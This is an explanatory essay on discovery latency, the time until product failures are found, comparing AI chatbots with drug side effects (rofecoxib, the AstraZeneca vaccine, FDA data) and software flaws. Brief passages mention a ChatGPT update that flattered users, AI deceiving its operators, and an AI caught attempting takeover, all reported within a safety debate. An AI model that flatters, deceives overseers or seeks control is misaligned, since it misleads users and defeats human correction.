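# How fast are AI failures found? Drug side effects and software vulnerabilities as comparisons

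## What it means for a failure to be found, and why the speed matters

Medicines, computer programs and AI chatbots all reach the public with faults that their makers have not noticed. A drug may have a side effect too rare to appear in its trials. A program may contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a chatbot may give some users false or dangerous answers that no tester provoked. A failure's discovery latency is the time from the release of the product, or of the change that caused the failure, to the first public report of the failure. This time varies widely. An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users drew complaints within days. New drugs in the United States whose harms emerged late had been on sale for a median of 4.2 years before regulators first acted, and vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, have lasted 4 years on average.

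For AI, the gap between days and years matters because some prominent arguments about safety take quick discovery more or less for granted.

### The argument from fast feedback

No test before release catches every failure, so developers also rely on finding failures afterwards. If a failure is found soon after release, the developer can correct it easily, while few people have encountered it, and apply the lesson to the next model. But if a failure takes four years to be found, a company that releases a model every six months can repeat it in eight releases before anyone outside complains, and by then its customers may have built a good deal on those models.

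OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version of the argument iterative deployment and explains it in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. At that time it expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in one jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the chance to learn something from each about the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and safeguards, and then restored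 limited access. The process worked in this case, but under favourable conditions, since the model had few users, all of them inside the company, and monitors were watching for trouble.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will not hand consequential decisions to an AI system until it has done well in less critical work, so a system prone to misreading its orders would fail early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, that "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". They are surely right about the robot, because everybody can see what it is doing. But another case in the essay fits their argument less well. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening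 reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. When the tool misses a case, hospital staff see a sick patient and nothing that points to the software. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on early failure alone, and also want defences that limit the damage from failures nobody foresaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this kind of feedback will not be enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people must get AI capable enough to kill everyone right on the "first critical try". He accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems, but says that with stronger ones "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He adds that some problems, such as deliberate deception of the operators, may never appear in systems weak enough to be safe. In *Irretrievability;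 or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA had built to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, that people can still learn from failures short of extinction, for instance by catching an AI in an attempt to take over. He also notes that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with the moon landing, after enough practice in similar but safer conditions. Some commenters on *Irretrievability* narrowed the dispute to whether people will learn enough from early failures, since neither side denies that they will learn something. Discovery latency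 determines how many rounds of learning fit into a given number of years. It cannot settle whether that learning will be enough, and a short latency does not help if the first occurrence is fatal.

### Release, report, confirmation, action

A failure's history has four moments: release, first public report, confirmation and action. A failure is confirmed when the maker, a regulator or researchers establish that it is real and what causes it. The action may be a warning, a fix, a rollback or a withdrawal. These moments are easy to confuse, and confusing them changes the measured delays a lot.

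In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's maker ships an update on 1 March that makes the chatbot sometimes convert teaspoons to millilitres wrongly in answers about children's medicine. On 19 March a parent posts a screenshot of the error. On 2 April the company's engineers reproduce it and trace it to a batch of training data, and on 9 April they withdraw the update. The discovery latency is 18 days, counted from the update to the screenshot. Counting to the engineers' confirmation would give 32 days, and counting to the withdrawal would give 39. The starting point can matter even more. If the chatbot had gone on sale exactly a year before the update, mistakenly counting from that launch to the screenshot would give 383 days.

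Outsiders seldom learn when the maker itself noticed a failure, but some laws count their deadlines from that date. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a reporting system for AI might work, cites a 2022 US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. The law gives the organisations it covers 72 hours to report an incident after they become aware of it, so a company could meet the deadline even if an intrusion had gone unnoticed for three years.

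The 4.2-year average for drugs measures the time until a regulator acts, and the 4-year average for software measures the time until a flaw is fixed, so neither is strictly a measure of the time to discovery.

### Discovery through use

Ordinary users find many failures by running into them. A simple model shows what sets the pace of this discovery through use. Let N be the number of exposures a day, an exposure being one use that could trigger the failure (a patient treated, a program run, a conversation held). Let p be the probability that an exposure triggers it, q the chance that the user recognises what happened as a failure, and r the chance that the user then reports it somewhere that someone collates reports. Reports arrive at an average rate of

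N × p × q × r per day.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a failure occurs in one in a million of them, or 100 times a day. If one affected user in 20 recognises the problem and one in 50 of those reports it, then q × r is one in a thousand. That gives 0.1 reports a day, or one every ten days.

Ten days is only the average wait. If failures occur independently, the chance that no report has arrived after t days is e^(−0.1t), or 37% after ten days and 5% after thirty. One complaint may not convince anyone, either. If the company needs five similar complaints to recognize a signal (a pattern in reports that calls for investigation), it will wait fifty days on average, and about 5,000 conversations will have gone wrong by then.

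On average, 1 / (q × r) failures happen before the first report, which is 1,000 here. This number doesn't depend on N or p, so a larger public shortens the wait in days but doesn't reduce how many conversations go wrong before anybody hears about the failure.

The wait is equally sensitive to all four factors. If the product had only 100,000 conversations a day, or if the failure were a thousand times rarer or a thousand times harder to recognise, the wait would grow from ten days to 10,000 days, about 27 years.

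The case for expecting AI failures to be found quickly rests mostly on the number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If every query has the same probability p of failure, their formula for the chance of at least one failure in n queries reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the one-in-a-million failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a day of 100 million conversations is almost certain to. In reality p differs from query to query, and much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour, so the failures probably cluster among people who ask about particular things.

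It is harder to be confident about recognition. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not anticipated, and q must have been close to one in that case. They also note that people can trace harm to a faulty transport product fairly easily, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media has caused. A chatbot that slowly worsens somebody's judgement looks more like the social media case. This harm also has a background rate, meaning it happens to people who never use the chatbot, so a user has little reason to blame the chatbot for it.

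As for r, Gailmard and colleagues note that there is no standard way to track what AI systems do once in use, and warn that voluntary reporting systems can suffer from under-reporting. The best-known public catalogue is the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analyses 962 of its incidents, explains that the database takes its cases from news and media, so its r is roughly the chance that a failure makes the news. A chatbot's insult to a journalist has a good chance of being included, while a thousand slightly wrong answers about tax would probably be missed.

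*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* applies a related model to drug safety. The model links exposures, adverse episodes and reports, and assumes that each episode produces at most one report and that every report describes something that really happened. Reports about chatbots can easily break the first assumption, since one screenshot may set off thousands of posts. The formula above also leaves out any delay between exposure and harm. For a drug that causes cancer, that delay may be many years, in addition to the wait for a report.

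### Discovery through search

Other failures are found because a person or an AI system searches for them. Finding them this way depends on the searchers' effort and skill, and only a little on how many people use the product. Many vulnerabilities have to be found by searching, because no ordinary user would send the input that triggers them. In the formula, p is practically zero for these vulnerabilities, so even a billion more runs of the program in ordinary use would not reveal them.

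The software industry has put a lot of work into searching for flaws. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan mention bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, and automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program far more odd inputs than a human could. Search can therefore speed up abruptly when a better tool arrives, whereas discovery through use gets faster only if use grows or people become better at noticing and reporting failures.

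Developers can also search AI models for failures before release. Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test query, the probability that a model will show some unwanted behaviour, even if the answer it gives is harmless. They then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But someone has to choose the behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues chose, for example, giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Users can come across failures that no tester would have thought to look for. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own tests: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

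A failure's discovery rate is the chance per unit of time that it will be found, if it hasn't been already. When some people use a product and others search it for failures, the discovery rates of the two groups add. Suppose a team of searchers has a 1% chance each day of finding a given failure. For the chatbot failure that users report every ten days, the team raises the daily rate from 0.10 to 0.11, which shortens the expected wait by only about a day. For the failure with a 27-year wait, the team cuts the expected wait to about 99 days.

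### Failures that nobody has found yet

Latency can be measured only for failures that someone has found, so every average for drugs, software or AI leaves out the failures still hidden, which probably include the ones that take longest to find. This bias is worst for new products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so in December 2026 no failure in it can have a recorded latency of much more than four years. If the drugs behind the 4.2-year median had been on sale for only four years, regulators would not yet have acted on at least half of them.

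## New drugs in the United States: harms found years after approval

In the United States, a company can sell a new drug once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged, mainly from clinical trials, that its benefits outweigh its harms. Most pivotal trials, which carry the most weight in this decision, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Trials of this size and length can measure a drug's common effects, but they are too small and too short to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear.

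### What a trial can miss

The risk of a reaction, such as liver failure, may be above zero even if none of the n patients who took a drug had it. If each patient has the same chance p of the reaction, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

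If a company treats 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks higher than one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure, and that would still be consistent with the trial results. If there are no cases among 1,000 patients on the drug in a pivotal trial, the company can rule out only risks higher than three in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a one-in-10,000 reaction, it would have to treat 30,000 people.

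The rule overstates what a trial can detect, because it assumes that investigators would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. They might if a healthy young adult's liver failed, but probably not if a seventy-year-old had a heart attack. The rule also ignores time. A six-month trial cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients it enrols. In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) adds that trial participants tend to be more alike than the patients who will later take the drug.

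### From approval to a regulator's warning

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, including 39 biologics (drugs derived from living organisms), until February 2017. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. The study counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new or strengthened boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications (public alerts from the FDA). These 123 events affected 71 drugs, or 32%. For those drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the times ran from 2.5 to 6.0 years.

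The median covers only the 71 drugs that had an event and leaves out the 151 that had none. Within 4.2 years of approval, the FDA had acted on about 36 drugs, or roughly 16% of the 222 it had approved. The 4.2 years include the time the FDA took to investigate, so the discovery latency must often have been shorter.

However, the youngest drugs in the study had been on sale for only about six years when it ended, and some of their harms will have surfaced since. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in the same journal, with up to 25 years of follow-up, in which half of the new boxed warnings took more than seven years to appear.

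Downing and colleagues also looked for features that predicted safety events. Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate, and drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline had 1.9 times the rate. But drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so haste alone can't explain the pattern. Perhaps the quickest reviews were of the easiest cases.

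Newer studies give different medians, mostly because they count different things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took some safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. But 33 of the 36 affected drugs had additions to the ordinary warnings section of the label, a milder step that Downing and colleagues did not count, and only six had a new boxed warning. Mild changes were also more common than severe events in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which covers 214 drugs for rare diseases. The labels of 69% changed for safety reasons, but only 14.5% of the drugs had a severe event, the first coming after 4.0 years on average. The fall in the median from 4.2 years to 2.2 is therefore not good evidence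 that the FDA now finds serious harms twice as fast.

In the cancer study, the FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs it had approved on condition of further studies that included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the 39 approved without that condition. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance may help to find harms. That may be so, but the FDA presumably also asks for safety analyses when it is already worried about a drug, which could explain some of the difference.

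### From launch to the first report

To separate discovery from action, somebody has to find the first report of each harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, did this for medicines that regulators or makers around the world had withdrawn, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each product they searched the medical literature for the earliest account of the reaction that led to the withdrawal. Among products launched after 1960, the medians were 4 years from launch to first report, 3 years from report to first withdrawal, and 10 years from launch to withdrawal. (Medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole.)

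Those 4 years are the closest figure in this literature to the time it takes to discover a harm, though they cover only drugs harmful enough to be withdrawn. A quarter of the products had a report within about a year, and another quarter had none for ten years or more. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that products with an earlier first report did not see faster action afterwards.

They concluded that the time from report to withdrawal had not consistently shortened. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, disagreed, using their data. For products launched from 1961 to 1975, he found a median of 8 years from launch to the first report and 5 more years to withdrawal. For products launched from 1991 to 2013, both medians were 1 year. Some of this improvement is surely real, since reporting systems developed after the thalidomide disaster of 1961, but part of it is an artefact. A list that ends in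 2013 can include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within 8 years, but can include a drug launched in 1965 if it was withdrawn within 48 years. Rawson argues more convincingly that there was never much reason for the two times to change together. How soon a doctor recognises a reaction depends on the reaction and on how many people take the drug, while the decision to withdraw depends on other matters, such as whether patients have an alternative.

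How quickly a drug's harm is found depends heavily on the type of harm. Lexchin traced 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and found that 22 were withdrawn, after a median of 1,271 days, or three and a half years. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic that caused aplastic anaemia, was withdrawn after 231 days. In aplastic anaemia the bone marrow stops making blood cells, and the condition is so rare that a few cases among users of one drug stand out. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, was withdrawn over cancers after 7,750 days, more than 21 years. Cancer is common, so a doctor who sees one more case has no particular reason to suspect a hormone. Lexchin counted from Canadian approval, however, so these figures miss any earlier warnings from countries where a drug was already on sale.

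*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) reports the longest delays of these studies. For 15 drugs and one device, the median time from approval to the first report of harm was 7.5 years. For most of the drugs that stayed on sale, a warning took about another 7.5 years. These products are not typical, because Bennett and colleagues chose best-sellers that had harmed very many people or led to very large legal settlements, and a harm that doctors find within months seldom does that much damage. From interviews and records, they also found a cause of delay that the other studies miss. Of 18 clinicians who published such harms, 11 suffered for it, and five of those described verbal threats from the manufacturer. Doctors who know of such cases may well hesitate to report harms.

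### How reports become a signal

Most pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of medicines after they go on sale, starts with voluntary reports. An American patient or doctor who suspects a side effect can report it to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, and manufacturers pass on the complaints they receive. Most suspected reactions go unreported. A systematic review by Hazell and colleagues, cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, put under-reporting as high as 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* gives a similar estimate from 2006, that people report 5% to 10% of reactions, but cautions that the true extent is unknown and may vary by drug.

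If about 6% of cases are reported, there are about 17 cases for every report. In the simple model of discovery through use, q × r, the chance that somebody both recognises and reports a failure, would be 0.06. This chance is not reliably higher for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes in six years, only 4% were reported to the national reporting programme. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

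The reports also lack a denominator, because nobody files a form to say that a drug did them no harm. Analysts therefore compare reports with other reports. They ask whether a drug and an event appear together more often than they would if chance alone paired them. Here is an invented database of a million reports:

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
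| All other drugs | 4,960 | 993,040 | 998,000 |
| All drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Drug X accounts for 0.2% of all reports. If it had no link with liver failure, it would account for about 0.2% of the 5,000 liver failure reports, or about 10. The database has 40 reports of liver failure on drug X, four times as many. A closely related measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of liver failure among reports on drug X (40 / 2,000 = 2.0%) with its share among reports on all other drugs (4,960 / 998,000 = 0.50%). Dividing the first share by the second also gives 4.0.

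The method still works when reactions are under-reported, as long as all kinds are under-reported equally. If people had reported twice as many reactions of every kind, every cell would double and the ratio would still be 4. Uneven reporting distorts the ratio. Suppose that drug X also causes nausea and that 18,000 patients report it. The drug now has 20,000 of the 1,018,000 reports. Chance alone would produce about 98 reports of liver failure with the drug, so the same 40 cases look like fewer than expected. News coverage can inflate the ratio by prompting reports about one drug and one event.

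Ratios can also be high by chance when few reports are expected. If chance predicts 0.1 reports of a drug-event pair, a single report gives a ratio of 10, and this will happen by chance for nearly one in ten such pairs. A large database contains many pairs, so a high ratio is only a signal, and someone still has to find out whether the drug caused the event.

In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS, its database of drug side-effect reports, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is meant to hold reports on every product the agency regulates. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so outsiders may see a pattern up to about three months sooner. That gain is small compared with delays of several years, and the new system does not address harms that nobody reports. *Adverse Events Centralized*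 (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change the rules on what companies must submit.

### Searching health records

Health records can supply the missing denominator, the number of people who took a drug. A 2007 law required the FDA to build an active surveillance system, now called Sentinel, which draws mainly on insurance claims. Each claim records a prescription or a diagnosis, so analysts can count everyone who took a drug, including those who stayed well, and compare their rate of illness with that of similar people who did not take it. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that the system covers current records for 128.7 million people.

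So far Sentinel has been more useful for checking suspicions than for raising them. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA used it to evaluate 11 new safety signals. One began with a single published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened in children on such drugs, and then approved changes to the drugs' labels. The FDA also uses Sentinel to scan widely used new drugs for any excess of illness, without choosing the harm in advance. By the end of 2024, these scans had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after a first look. Even with a very large database, the FDA can't monitor a drug this way until enough people have taken it. Of 12 drugs for which it had planned Sentinel monitoring at approval, the FDA was still checking whether enough people took seven of them.

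FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry, reports 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016. They had contributed to 4 safety communications, 12 label changes and one withdrawal. These counts understate how useful the analyses were, because many had other purposes, such as tracking drug shortages, and a finding of no extra risk is also useful.

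Two recent decisions about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and include Ozempic and Zepbound, show why a suspected side effect needs checking. After reports of suicidal thoughts among users, the FDA reviewed the evidence, found no increased risk, and in January 2026 asked manufacturers to remove a warning from some of the labels. The other decision added a warning about eye damage. In 2024, a Danish study of 424,152 people with diabetes linked semaglutide, the ingredient of Ozempic, to twice the usual risk of a rare loss of blood flow to the optic nerve, which can damage sight. The FDA funded its own study, for which Patorno, Desai and colleagues wrote the protocol, *Risk of Non-arteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy (NAION)*. The British regulator, the MHRA, warned of the risk in February 2026 in *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*. In November, about two years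 after the Danish study, the FDA ordered a warning on 12 GLP-1 drugs, as Coffey (2026) reported in *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*.

Insurers and other partners in Sentinel keep their own data in a common format. The FDA wants to move to a central platform, Sentinel 3.0, where its own staff would run analyses that contractors run now. In January 2026 it announced a bridge contract to keep the existing system running in the meantime (FDA, *Intent to Award Sole Source Contract*, 2026).

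### Two late warnings from 2025

On 22 January 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning to glatiramer, an injected drug for multiple sclerosis, because it can cause anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. The agency had approved the drug 28 years earlier, in December 1996. It had found 82 cases worldwide, with six deaths, in more than 3 million patient-years of use. That is about one known case per 37,000 patient-years. At that rate, a six-month trial of 1,000 patients (500 patient-years) would have had little more than a 1% chance of including a case.

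Rarity explains only part of the delay. Many patients feel flushed, breathless or tight in the chest just after an injection of glatiramer, and usually recover within half an hour. Anaphylaxis can begin in the same way, so patients and doctors could easily mistake it for the harmless reaction. Anaphylaxis can also occur more than a year after the patient starts the drug, as it did in 19 of the 82 cases.

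But most of the delay came after the harm was discovered. The FDA's references include a severe case that doctors published in April 2005, so the discovery latency was at most a little over eight years. The boxed warning came nearly twenty years after that publication.

The other case is cetirizine, an allergy medicine sold as Zyrtec. The FDA approved it in December 1995 and warned in May 2025, more than 29 years later, that people who stop taking it after long use may develop severe itching. The agency had identified 209 cases involving cetirizine or its close relative levocetirizine, reported between April 2017 and July 2023. It counted only reports from that period, so the figures don't show when the first case was reported.

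Pivotal trials were poorly suited to finding this harm because the median user in these reports had taken the medicine for 33 months, and the itching began only after they stopped, typically two days later. The itching was also easy to mistake for a returning allergy. Even so, 87% of the reports came from the users themselves. Their accounts included unusually good evidence that stopping the medicine caused the itching, since 92 of the 93 people who restarted it and then stopped again also itched again. Insurance claims would have been less useful because over-the-counter purchases seldom generate a claim, and Americans bought more than 60 million packages of these medicines that way in 2022.

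## Heart attacks from rofecoxib and clots from a COVID-19 vaccine: slow and fast discovery

Glatiramer's allergic reactions and cetirizine's itching were easy to mistake for something harmless. Heart attacks among users of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, were just as easy to attribute to other causes, because many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway. It took more than five years to establish that the drug caused some of them. European regulators needed only three months to link AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to a rare kind of blood clot, although in both cases they relied heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients.

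| | Rofecoxib | AstraZeneca vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 May 1999 | 4 January 2021 |
| First public report | March 2000 (10 months) | Early March 2021 (about 9 weeks) |
| Confirmation | September 2004 (5 years 4 months) | 7 April 2021 (3 months) |
| Action | New label in April 2002, withdrawal in September 2004 | One batch suspended in March 2021, new side effect listed in April |

Rofecoxib and the COVID-19 vaccine differed much more in how long it took to confirm the harm than in how long it took to first report it. Rofecoxib's harm became public fairly soon, and then people argued about it for four and a half years.

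### The VIGOR trial and its two readings

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach and makes it harder for blood to clot. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, so Merck hoped it would not damage the stomach. The drug went on sale on 24 May 1999, according to a law journal article (Berman, 2021). Sandra Kweder of the FDA told the US Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib in the trials before approval, and that they showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke.

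Merck had meanwhile begun a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that rofecoxib caused fewer ulcers and bleeds. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports the results. The 8,076 patients, who had rheumatoid arthritis, took either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, patients on rofecoxib had about half the rate of serious stomach and gut problems, 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5 for those on naproxen. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen.

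Merck made the difference public in March 2000 and the full paper appeared in November. Bombardier and colleagues described it as "a reduction in the rate of myocardial infarction in the naproxen group", as if naproxen had prevented heart attacks and rofecoxib had no effect on them. This reading had some basis, since naproxen hinders clotting, as aspirin does, and the trial's designers had foreseen that it might prevent some heart attacks. VIGOR couldn't settle the matter because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that patients with rheumatoid arthritis would not have tolerated months without pain relief. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, Drazen (2005) listed three explanations that the data had allowed: rofecoxib caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or the difference was due to chance.

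The dispute was about the background rate, meaning how often similar patients on neither drug would have had heart attacks. In the complete data, patients on rofecoxib had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years and patients on naproxen had 0.15. If the background rate was 0.15, rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five. If it was 0.74, rofecoxib did not raise the risk, and naproxen prevented four heart attacks in five, a far larger effect than aspirin has. Mukherjee (2001) estimated the background rate from the placebo groups of four aspirin trials as 0.52 per 100 patient-years, lower than the rate on rofecoxib. But those trials had not selected patients for rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of a heart attack.

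The published figures also understated the difference. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported that the paper had omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Including them raised that group's count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. At least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases by July 2000, more than four months before publication. Bombardier and colleagues had reassured readers that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients who should already have been taking aspirin, and that the difference among the other patients was not significant. With the missing cases, the relative risk among those other patients rose from 2.25 to 3.00, still just short of significance.

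### Why confirmation took until 2004

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, and the agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001. The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results, according to a Senate Finance Committee hearing. The new label described the heart attacks, but not in its "Warnings" section. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, complained about this omission in his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, and said the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

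Other evidence conflicted. A placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease had shown no increase in cardiovascular risk after 14 months. Some studies of medical records found a higher risk, mainly at the high dose, and others found no increase. Graham pointed to two of these studies from 2002. One found twice the risk of heart attack at the high dose. The other found that naproxen did not affect the risk of heart attack, which undercut Merck's explanation of VIGOR. Kweder argued that such studies are hard to interpret because smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and aspirin also affect the risk. She thought long placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance of an answer.

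The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 patients who took 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo each day. In the rofecoxib group, 46 patients had a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed clotting event in 3,059 patient-years (1.50 per 100). In the placebo group, 26 did in 3,327 patient-years (0.78 per 100). The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

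The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the harm came to light "only by happenstance". Kweder credited the FDA's vigilance in requiring long trials. Topol's explanation fits the timing better. APPROVe, a polyp trial, began enrolling patients in February 2000, before Merck had announced the VIGOR result, and stopped only about two months early, so its schedule largely determined when the harm was confirmed. But luck doesn't explain why the heart attacks were counted, because Merck had planned to monitor cardiovascular events in its trials. An independent committee reviewed each suspected case without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

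Merck might have found the answer sooner by adding up its own trials. Joseph Ross and colleagues later did this for all 30 of its placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants, and calculated what a running total would have shown at different dates:

| Data up to | Rate of death or cardiovascular events, rofecoxib ÷ placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
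| April 2002 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | under 0.001 |

By this calculation, the trials already pointed to harm more than three years before the withdrawal. But the early figures are uncertain. The first has a confidence interval from 0.93 to 5.81, and the estimated excess fell from 118% to 35% in six months. Someone who keeps checking a running total will also reach a p-value of 0.05 by chance more than one time in twenty. Even so, a regulator could reasonably have issued a stronger warning on this evidence, particularly since VIGOR also pointed to harm. MDedge's *Was rofecoxib CV risk evident 2001* reported that the data emerged only through lawsuits, so outsiders could not have done the calculation at the time. Merck called the methods flawed, and all the researchers had at some point worked as consultants for people suing the company.

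About 80 million people took rofecoxib before its withdrawal. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) apply the excess risk in APPROVe to all 80 million and get a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That is probably too high, though even a tenth of it would be 130,000. Patients in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average, while many ordinary users must have taken it for only a few weeks.

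### Blood clots with too few platelets

AstraZeneca's vaccine went into general use in Britain on 4 January 2021. In early March, Austria suspended one batch after a recipient died with clots in several blood vessels, and other countries soon paused their programmes. By 16 March about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The European Medicines Agency had by then reviewed 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain and 7 of clots in many vessels at once, according to its *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). The agency found no sign of a faulty batch and considered a link with the vaccine possible but not proven.

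These cases stood out because the patients also had low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. Doctors expect a patient with too few platelets to bleed, so clots and a low count together are a surprise. A doctor who sees both will look for an unusual cause, and in the spring of 2021 a recent vaccination was an obvious candidate. The clinical trials had given little warning. The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021) reports that low platelet counts in the trials were mostly mild.

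Reports increased quickly once the first cases were in the news. By 22 March the European database held 62 reports of clots in the brain's veins, up from the 18 the agency had reviewed six days earlier, while the number of people vaccinated had grown only from about 20 million to 25 million. Presumably doctors were now looking for such cases and recognising earlier ones. On 29 March the agency consulted outside experts, including haematologists and neurologists (European Medicines Agency, *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*). On 7 April its safety committee concluded that the vaccine's product information should list clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect (European Medicines Agency, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 6-9 April 2021*, 2021).

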